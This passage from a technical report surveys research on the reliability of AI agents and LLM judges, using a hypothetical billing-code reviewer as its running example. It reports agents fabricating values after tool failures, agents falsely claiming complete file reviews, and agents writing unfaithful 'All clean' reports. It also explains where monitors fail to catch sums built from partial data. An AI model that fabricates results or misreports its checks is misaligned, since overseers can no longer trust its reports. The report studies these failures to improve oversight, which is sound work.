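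A tool failure that returns an explicit error is less safe when the agent can look for a way around it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced nine types of fault. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the rate of confident fabrication ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 15.3% of runs. The study counts as fabrication any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, so some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes.

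Agents fabricated most often when they received partial data, in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750. To confirm that the content of the result was responsible, the researchers made the same calls fail in different ways. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an outright denial.

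A simple instruction can help if the model can see that something is missing. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer with a line reading "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and listed what counted as a failure, such as an empty result or a redacted value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked perfect. The experiment therefore can't measure how often the line would make a model reject good data.

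A general appeal to honesty was less effective. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, which lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It didn't reduce fabrication for partial data, where an agent that believes it has all the rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

### Checking answers against tool output

Kaynar and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor the agents. In an early version, the monitor judged only whether the final answer was fabricated. Its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

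In the final version, programs did most of the checking. A program picked out the main values in the answer and looked for them in the tool outputs. If the answer was a total, average or count, the program recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved. If the answer contained no value to check, the program prompted the agent to restate it. The monitor model then judged only whether the answer addressed the original question. An agent whose answer was rejected could revise it once, so a mistaken rejection did limited harm.

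With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Sonnet 4.6 also advised the agents after errors during the run, and it was stronger than any of them, so the checks on final answers may not account for all of the improvement.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where agents needed it most. Fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never stepped in during 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, because no error triggered it. A total calculated from half the rows also passes the check, since it matches the rows the agent received. To catch that mistake, the program needs an independent count of how many rows there should be.

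### Tools that work but mislead

A tool can also work correctly but describe its result badly. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool returned the first 20 of 4,772 under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document, although it had stopped after a million characters.

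Jeffries tested three models as evaluators by having them check 30 false answers against the tool's output. One answer, for example, claimed that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments when the output had the original kind of wording, and rejected them in all 90 when it disclosed what was missing. The tool's result and the answers were the same in both cases.

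The evaluators could hardly have done better with the original wording, because nothing they saw contradicted the answers. The question they were asked also mattered. In another test, two evaluators judged each of 46 false answers written by agents. When asked whether an answer was *correct* instead of *supported*, but not given the missing facts, they still accepted 98%. When given the facts, they accepted 61% if asked only whether the answer was supported and none if asked whether it was correct. A billing reviewer should therefore judge whether a change is safe, not merely whether the test report supports the developer's account of it.

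Clearer wording didn't prevent every error. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and agents often gave a document number when the user needed a scan number. Labeling the numbers reduced the evaluators' acceptance of such answers only from 60% to 47%. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs. The test cases came from known defects, so the figures don't show how common unclear wording is. The improved wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, which may account for part of the effect.

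Anyone with access to the code can find these defects fairly easily. Jeffries wrote a short prompt asking a coding agent to compare what each tool does with what a model reads in its output. The agent checked an older version of the archive system and found the two known defects that were still present, along with twelve new ones.

### When to withhold a verdict

A reviewer needs a record of what its tools did as well as what they returned. The table applies this to the billing project.

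| Problem | What to record | When to withhold a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loud failure: the test tool returns an error | The command, the error, any retries, and which check is missing | A rule depends on the missing check and no other evidence can replace it |
| Silent failure: the test report is empty or incomplete | The number of tests expected and the number run | The numbers differ, or nobody knows how many to expect |
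| Misleading success: a code search reports no other retries, but covered only some folders | The folders searched, any limit on results, and whether any figures are estimates | The verdict depends on a total or on something being absent, and the search may not have covered everything |

As with handoff notes, software should fill in the counts and limits where it can.

One missing check can be enough to prevent a reviewer from passing a change, because a pass requires evidence that the change breaks none of the rules. The reviewer can still fail the change if it finds a single clear violation. For example, if the rules ban automatic retries and the reviewer finds one in the code, it can reject the change even if the test tool is down.

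A withheld verdict should block the merge and go to someone who can supply what is missing. That may be the team lead when rules conflict, and it is whoever can repair the tool when one fails. Under these rules, the first reviewer would have withheld its approval at change 210, and someone could have repaired the test tool thirty changes before the second reviewer arrived.

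## Can an evaluator tell that it has become unreliable?

A reviewer can withhold a doubtful verdict only if it or its software detects a problem. At change 200, the billing team could ask its reviewer whether the verdicts are still as good as they were at change 20. The reviewer could answer with three kinds of self-report, and the team would have to check each one differently.

The reviewer can state its confidence in a verdict, such as 90%, but the team can test this only over many verdicts with known answers. The reviewer can also report that it lacks something, such as the wording of a rule. The team needs a list of what the job requires to check this, because a log doesn't show what the reviewer should have received. If the reviewer says which files it read and which tests it ran, the team can compare that directly with the log of its tool calls.

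### Confidence in a verdict

Suppose the reviewer gives 100 verdicts. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 51 right, which is 85%. It states 70% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$$

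Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$ and $N$ is the total, so the reviewer's confidence is off by seven points on average. But a reviewer that was right 75% of the time and stated 75% confidence in every verdict would have an ECE of zero, and its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which verdicts to recheck.

Models tend to be too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan registered in advance. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science questions, because their confidence varied less than their accuracy. If a long session makes judging harder, an evaluator's accuracy could therefore fall much further than its confidence.

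One of their tests resembles judging. The models read answers, about half of them deliberately false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. On average, these probabilities were higher than the share of answers that were correct. Overconfidence here meant believing answers too readily, which would lead a reviewer to pass bad work.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of measuring a judge's confidence. One method asks the judge to state its confidence as a number. Another runs the judge ten times and counts how often it gives the majority verdict. A third trains a linear probe to estimate from the judge's internal activations whether the verdict is right. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in points, for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters.

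| Source of the confidence estimate | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's stated confidence | 13.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 20.2 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear probe | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

Agreement among this judge's repeated runs was a worse guide to its accuracy than asking it how confident it was, because it often repeated its mistakes. The probe did best on PPE Correctness, which comes from the same collection as its training data, and on JudgeBench. It did worst on RewardBench, an easier test where the judges were usually right and high confidence was usually justified. A probe requires access to the model's internals and thousands of labeled verdicts. The researchers tested the probe on separate comparisons, not on verdicts made late in a long session.

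A team without that access could correct the stated numbers instead. *Temperature scaling* turns a stated probability $s$ into a corrected one $q$ with a single setting $T$:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/T}$$

With $T = 2$, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a stated confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The team chooses $T$ to fit verdicts whose correct answers are known.

Such a correction may not work on a different kind of task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested 13 judges, most of them small, on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. A correction fitted on one kind and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labeled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without either labels from that task or assumptions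 about how the tasks are related. Two sets of cases can look the same and get the same scores from the judge, yet differ in how many answers are correct. Similarly, a correction fitted at change 20 of a session may no longer hold at change 200.

Conversation can also worsen a model's calibration. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and then sent one message trying to talk it out of its answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE), based on the probabilities it assigned to its own words, rose by about 20, 14 and 10 points on three datasets. On the dataset with the largest rise, the ECE of its stated confidence went from 22 to 42 points. A probe trained on such conversations kept the error below ten points at every turn, so the model's activations still held useful information missing from its stated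 confidence. The model was small, and it was answering questions rather than acting as a judge.

Agents' confidence falls too late and too little in long runs. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents were on average 77% confident halfway through their tasks and 65% confident at the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded.

Extra context can also reduce the checking that might reveal a mistake. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. Five models lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points of accuracy, and all of them produced shorter reasoning. The researchers then cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning on easier problems and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time without the Shakespeare and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. It also wrote "wait"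 about half as often with the added text. If this also happens to evaluators, a long context could make them less accurate and less likely to notice their mistakes.

### When someone challenges the verdict

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, examined whether asking a model "Are you sure?" helps show if its verdict is sound. It tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, including spotting unsafe or toxic text and telling human writing from AI writing.

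The researchers first tested changes that added no new information: repeating the request, adding a random string to the prompt, or swapping the order of two arguments. The judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts. The researchers then challenged each verdict for ten turns. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten. On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two points counted as a difference.

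| Challenge | Two options, turn 1 | Two options, turn 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 | Five-point scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| A counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| An expert's supposed disagreement | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| A made-up consensus of reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Another model adapting its arguments | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

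Stability under repetition poorly predicted stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts, the fewest of any model tested, when the researchers just repeated or reformatted the request, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

Most of the verdicts that changed under challenge went from right to wrong. The share was 56% to 63% under the scripted challenges and 70% under the adaptive persuader. Chance could explain part of this, because a judge that was right on 60% of items and reversed its verdicts at random would also go from right to wrong in 60% of its changes. The result therefore shows that giving way lowers accuracy, but not that judges give way more easily when they are right. Still, the judges did not change mainly their wrong verdicts, as they would have if they could identify which verdicts were weak.

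How strongly the nine judges agreed on an item before any challenge was the best predictor of which verdicts would change. Its average correlation with those changes was 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for a judge's own consistency across repeated runs.

The rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers chose borderline items. On an unselected sample from one dataset, the scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, although the adaptive persuader succeeded about as often as it had on the borderline items. The study didn't include code review. But if a developer disputes a rejection in the billing project, the reviewer should reverse it only for a reason it can check, such as a test result or a current rule.

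### Noticing that something is missing

The most encouraging result for self-report comes from Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drugs, had it compress the list about 37-fold, and asked about 20 of the facts. It answered 40% correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 60%.

This was one run with 20 questions. Even with 12 honest admissions out of 12, the true rate of wrong answers could still be as high as 22%. The 40% may not be stable either, because in the same paper's comparison across models, Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly after milder compression (five- to twenty-fold). That comparison reports only the share of correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model admitted those losses.

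The paper also contains evidence against relying on such admissions. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project rules in a simulated conversation of 88 turns, including a retry limit of seven instead of the usual three. After three rounds of compaction, 46% of the rules survived, and the retry limit was among those lost. The model kept working with ordinary defaults and didn't mention that any rules were missing.

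The two tests differ in what prompts the model to look. A question about a particular drug names the missing fact, so the model can search its summary and find nothing. Nobody asks about a forgotten rule. The billing reviewer might correctly answer "I don't have that" if the team asked for the wording of the retry ban, yet approve a retry without hesitation. (The silent evidence loss that Lei and Liu describe is just as easy to miss.)

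*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested this problem in judges that had to decide whether a cited document was still in force, using the texts and a publisher's record of which documents had replaced which. With a correct record, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When links were missing from the record, they caught far fewer outdated citations among the affected documents than when they had only the texts, and they usually didn't mention the gap. Adding a true note that no replacement was *recorded* didn't prevent this. When warned that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges performed much as they had with only the texts, with similar false alarms. The judges could therefore use a warning about the record, but they rarely gave one themselves.

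A judge can also identify a problem and then ignore it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, and some then gave a one-sided verdict even though their own list had evidence on both sides. A team should therefore read any list of doubts separately from the verdict.

Even an explicit "not enough information" verdict may not come from the judge. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 such verdicts and found that the judge had abstained in 15, while a validation rule in the software had overridden the judge's decision in the other 18. Software that withholds verdicts, as the billing team's should, needs to record what the judge decided before the rule applied. Otherwise the team may take a verdict withheld by the rule as evidence that the reviewer can detect when it lacks enough information.

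### Managing the context with help

Models can make useful decisions about their context when the software gives them criteria to apply. In Li and colleagues' experiments on self-compacting agents, GLM-4.7-Flash answered 46.4% of search questions correctly when it used a rubric to decide when to summarize. It answered 41.0% correctly without the rubric, 41.5% with summaries at fixed intervals, and 36.6% with no summaries.

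The rubric mostly covers visible events, such as whether a sub-task is finished, and not whether the model's answer is right. Knowing whether the answer is right would help the model decide when to summarize. On olympiad mathematics, fixed-interval summaries changed a small Qwen model's answer from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. A hypothetical policy that skipped every summary when the current answer was already right would have scored 52.9%, compared with 45.5% for the self-compacting model.

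A reviewer completes a sub-task with each verdict, so if it followed the same rubric, it might decide to compact after every change. The rubric would help it choose when to compact, but not judge whether its last 50 verdicts were sound. The study tested only open models, and Li and colleagues note that stronger models may recognize context rot without a rubric.

Models can also misjudge the size of their own context, and a dashboard can help. When Xu and colleagues asked four models to estimate their total context size, the median error was between 43% and 84%, depending on the model. It fell to zero once the VISTA dashboard displayed the size. On long office tasks, the full system succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% without the dashboard and 22.7% for an ordinary agent. The agent archived material 255 times and retrieved it 57 times without the dashboard, compared with 69 and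 105 times with it.

The zero error means that the models could read a number from the screen, not that they were aware of their own state. A reviewer's dashboard could also show the number of tests in the last report or the date of each rule, but software would have to supply those facts too. Neither study tested whether such information lets a judge recognize that its verdicts have worsened.

### Saying what it checked

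The evidence on whether reviewers accurately report their own checks is stronger, and mostly unfavorable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, including a billing service, a payments service and a collection of mathematical proofs. The study compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line found only in that file had entered the agent's context.

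The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete reviews, it admitted the gap 19.6% of the time, didn't mention it 27.5% of the time, and falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it either admitted the gap (25 of its 100 runs) or falsely claimed a complete review (36 runs). Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap.

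Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. Much of that difference may arise because an agent can't find a defect in a file it never opened. The false claim does separate harm, because it implies that the team doesn't need to look again.

All the files fit in the models' context windows, and each run was a single task, so the false accounts didn't require weeks of accumulated context. Such accounts are therefore a poor sign of decline, since a reviewer that misreports its checks at change 200 may have done the same at change 1.

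A report can also describe a real action but claim too much for it. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a code checker and reduced the output to a line stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", although the line shows only that the checker ran to the end. The billing reviewer's statement at change 210 that it found no failing tests invites the same mistake. (Inventing a result after a tool fails is a different fault.)

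Comparing the report with a log works only if the log records the relevant facts. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process restored a database fault about once a second after agents repaired it. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after a test passed in the brief interval before the fault returned. The log would confirm that the agent ran the test and it passed, but the fault was not fixed.

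Logs can have gaps too. *Hearsay* (2026) found misleading entries or omissions in 33 of 395 unaltered records written by agent software, mostly because tool calls were missing. If the billing reviewer claims a check that the log doesn't contain, the team should look for evidence of it elsewhere, such as in the test server's records, before concluding that the reviewer made it up.

### A test of self-reported decline

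No published study appears to have compared an evaluator's own report of whether its judgment declined over a long session with its measured accuracy. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* proposes that an evaluator should measure the gap between its model of a system and the system itself, so that it can tell when to revise that model. This proposal does not show that any current evaluator can do so.

A direct test would need both healthy and damaged review sessions, some short and some long. Experimenters could damage a session by removing a rule from its summary, leaving an outdated rule in place, or supplying empty test reports. They would copy each session at several points and have separate copies judge the same set of new changes with known correct verdicts. Another copy would estimate how many of those changes it would judge correctly, list any rules or evidence it lacked, and say whether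 the team should restart it.

The mix of sessions matters because an evaluator that always asked for a restart would catch every decline, and one that had learned that long contexts are risky could do fairly well by estimating the length of its context. The experimenters should compare the evaluator's estimates with a simple rule, such as restarting after every 50 changes. They should also give the session's record to a fresh copy of the same model and ask for the same estimate. If the fresh copy did as well, the evaluator's own report would add nothing to an outside reading of the record.

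The experimenters would then check whether the estimates tracked accuracy. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in the damaged sessions while the estimate fell only from 92% to 90%, the team couldn't use the estimate to decide when to restart. The experimenters should also vary the question. They would ask some copies only "Are your verdicts still reliable?" and ask others to quote the current rule on retries and give the number of tests in the last report. If only the specific questions revealed the damage, the team could include them in every review, but someone would have to know in advance which rules and reports to ask about.

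## How can reliability be measured from outside?

A team can measure an evaluator's reliability without relying on its account of itself, by comparing its verdicts with known answers. Two simpler checks are to run the evaluator again and to count how often it agrees with people, but the results of both are easy to misread.

### Repeating a verdict

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three test sets, MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Yet it changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

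Averaging several runs has the same limitation. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used 12 models to score 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two runs were enough for stable scores, and further runs didn't make them more accurate. On essays for a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores, because taking 200 points off every essay doesn't change the ranking, even though it would fail many students who deserved to pass.

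Some teams use reliability statistics from exam testing that need neither repeated runs nor correct answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated one such statistic for Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 4.72% of its checklist verdicts wrong. The statistic was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free ones, so it described the test items and gave almost no information about the judge.

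### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose people check all 300 changes in the billing project and find 30 faulty ones. The table compares their labels with the reviewer's verdicts.

| | People: sound | People: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes | 258 | 24 | 282 |
| Reviewer fails | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

The reviewer agrees with people on 264 changes, or 88%. But most changes are sound and the reviewer passes most changes, so the two would often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

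$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the reviewer assigned its 282 passes and 18 fails at random. $p_e = 0.94 \times 0.90 + 0.06 \times 0.10 = 0.852$, so kappa is $(0.88 - 0.852)/(1 - 0.852)$, or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewer that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and has a kappa of zero. If half the changes were faulty and the reviewer failed half of all changes, 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

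Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. In their table, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 85.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.484. Correcting for chance explains only a small part of this gap. With the chance rate of one third that they give, 85% agreement would produce a kappa of about 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to 65% agreement. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. The two figures are therefore a poor basis for converting agreement into kappa elsewhere.

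A good score on one benchmark also may not predict a good score on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The billing team would learn more from testing a judge on a hundred of its own changes than from either benchmark.

Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. The reviewer in the table has a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of only 20%, because it misses 24 of the 30 faults. These two figures are more useful to the team than the kappa of 0.19, and the team can also use them to correct the reviewer's pass rate.

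### Correcting the pass rate

Let $\theta$ be the true share of sound work and $p$ the share that the evaluator passes. The evaluator passes some sound work correctly and some faulty work by mistake, so

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

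$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If an evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.9 (it passes 90% of sound work) and a specificity of 0.8 (it rejects 80% of faulty work), an observed pass rate of 70% means that $0.5/0.7$, or 71.4%, of the work is sound. If specificity falls to 0.6 late in a long session while the work stays the same, the pass rate rises to $0.714 \times 0.9 + 0.286 \times 0.4$, or 75.7%. The coding agents seem to have improved, but the pass rate rose because the evaluator missed more faults.

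If the team still uses the old specificity, the correction makes this error worse, turning 75.7% into 79.6% when the true figure is still 71.4%. Lee and colleagues allow the share of sound work to differ between the labeled examples and the real work, but they assume the judge's error rates are the same in both. They consider this reasonable because teams normally use the same model and prompt for both. A long session keeps the model and the prompt but changes the rest of the context, so error rates measured at change 20 may no longer hold at change 200.

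The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

where $q_1$ is sensitivity, $q_0$ is specificity, $n$ is the number of verdicts, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labeled sound and faulty examples. With 300 verdicts and 100 labeled examples of each kind, the 71.4% in the example has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The apparent gain late in the session is smaller than that.

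Human labels may give a more precise estimate on their own than when they are used to correct an AI judge. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, estimating a win rate directly from the human labels would have been more precise than using the labels to correct the judge, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

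The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, shows when to distrust the correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, and a small value magnifies every error in the other figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that the same judge's value can differ greatly depending on which model's answers it judges. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when judging one model and 0.38 when judging another. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Using one set for the billing reviewer's early and late verdicts could mislead the team in the same way, so the team should measure the error rates at both points before comparing pass rates.

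### Fixed items and continuous checks

An anchor set lets a team repeat that measurement without labeling new work each time. In *Who Drifted*, Li tracks the gap between the judge's score and a fixed human label on each anchor. The product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

When a team checks for changes after every item, it is hard to tell a real change from chance. A test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the team runs the test once. Li reran an ordinary test of this kind on a rolling window after every new anchor score, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of sequences in which nothing had changed.

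*Anytime-valid* tests solve this problem, and Li's version works like a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each anchor that the judge has become more lenient. Let $g_i$ be the gap on anchor $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $g_0$ be the average gap before monitoring began. Each bet multiplies the stake by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i (g_i - g_0)$$

where the size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap still averages $g_0$, so the bets are fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. If $W_n$ is the stake after $n$ anchors, a theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that

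$$\Pr\left(W_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

If the team raises an alarm when the stake reaches 10, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the team checks. Li scores five criteria on the main dataset and bets in both directions on each, making ten bets in total, so the same guarantee requires a stake of 100. If every gap were 0.1 above its old average and $\lambda$ were 1, the stake would grow by 10% per anchor and pass 100 after 49 anchors.

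With 200 anchors, one in every five items, Li's test raised a false alarm in 3% of unchanged sequences. It detected a real but subtle change of judge version in all 60 runs on ratings of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on ratings of summaries. With 50 anchors, one in every 20 items, it detected the same change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Li also gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, which made the product seem to get worse. Li used two alarms, one for the product and one for the judge, and attributed the change to the judge if the judge's alarm went off first or within a set number of items after the product's alarm. With a limit of 300 items, this rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

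This kind of monitoring suits a service that judges thousands of items. Li's test took a median of about 500 items to detect the subtle change, and the whole billing project has only 300 changes. A small project would do better to judge all its anchors at a few planned points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests 100 items by default, including some borderline cases because they respond most to drift. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to reveal four of five changes of judge version, but detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100.

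### Anchors inside a long session

Li's anchors are separate calls to the judge, so they can't reveal a decline within a long session. None of these studies tested anchors inside one.

The billing team could measure reliability with saved copies of its session from changes 20, 100 and 200. Each anchor would get its own copy, so the live reviewer would never see the anchors and no anchor would affect the next. The team would also run the same anchors in fresh sessions on the same dates, with the current rules supplied, to distinguish a decline within the session from a change in the model.

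| Fresh sessions | Copies of the long session | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Worse | The session's accumulated context |
| Worse | Worse by about as much | A change in the model, its prompt or the software that runs it |
| Worse | Much worse | Both |

The number of anchors needed depends on how small a decline the team wants to detect. If specificity fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and nearly all the changed verdicts went from fail to pass, about 45 faulty anchors would usually be enough. Detecting a five-point drop could take several hundred.

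If a service doesn't let a team copy a session, the team has to put anchors into the live one, which can change what it is trying to measure. Earlier verdicts shifted later ones in Temkit's experiments, and the verdict on a repeated anchor can also be influenced by the earlier verdict on that same anchor. The team should therefore use different anchors of similar difficulty at each point and vary which ones come first across sessions. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses a more formal version of this precaution, a sequence that balances when each item appears and what comes just before it.

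The evaluator might also recognize an anchor as a test and judge it more carefully than real work. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), two AI judges rated how much the study's questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7. For one group of 30 questions, this rating was unrelated to how much the tested models' answers shifted. That is mildly reassuring, but the study tested models' dispositions, not evaluators, and nearly all its questions may have looked so much like tests that differences in the ratings didn't matter. The billing team can reduce the risk by making anchors from real past changes and keeping their usual file names, descriptions and test reports.

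Even "frozen" labels can go out of date. The correct verdict on a change that retries a payment was a pass before change 120 and a fail afterward. The team should check every label whenever a rule changes. It should correct the labels on the retry anchors but keep the anchors, since they can show whether the reviewer still applies the old rule.

### Planted faults in matched pairs

A team can also create items with known answers by planting faults. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk in which a script handles every request correctly. A program then changes one step, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund, and replays the run. Each faulty run has a matching correct run, and nobody has to label either one.

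One judge with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faults, but it also rejected every one of the 100 sound runs, so its $D$ was about zero. $D$, the difference between the two rejection rates, measures the same thing as the denominator in the pass-rate correction, since

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{faulty}) - P(\text{fail} \mid \text{sound}) = \text{specificity} - (1 - \text{sensitivity})$$

In the worked example, $D$ falls from 0.7 to 0.5 when the reviewer starts missing more faults.

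Without the twins for comparison, a judge's detection rate can change even when its ability to detect faults has not. Mohammadi took the judge that saw only the final reply and reran it on a newer version of the software that runs the model. It flagged far fewer of the faults that left the reply unchanged, and its detection rate for one type fell by 54 points. Its $D$ on these faults was zero in both runs.

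Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. A judge that checked every step caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a language model, rather than the script, ran the desk, the agent stopped too early in 13 of 60 runs, and the same judge caught only 6 of them. The seven it missed ended in replies that sounded like finished answers, unlike any of the planted cases. A specificity measured on planted faults could therefore be too high for the pass-rate correction.

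The wording of a planted fault can matter as much as its type. Mohammadi added a false promise to some replies, using one of four sentences each time. The step-checking judge caught one of these sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught only one of the 42 appearances of the other three. Testing a judge on ten copies of one fault therefore gives much weaker evidence of its reliability than testing it on ten different faults.

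*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes similar pairs from ordinary text by damaging good answers, for example by cutting sentences, altering numbers or adding repetition. The paper also lists ways to damage an agent's trajectory, such as corrupting a tool result, but reports results only for text and one small judge. The billing team could do the same with changes that people have already checked, by removing one safeguard from a copy of each. Some pairs should test the retry ban, and some should depend on an earlier change, because a reviewer can catch a fault that is obvious in the change itself without remembering the rest of the project.

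### Choosing which verdicts to recheck

Anchors and planted faults measure how often an evaluator is wrong, but they don't identify which of its real verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this for a panel of judges without using human labels. Their risk score, SCUR, combines three signals:

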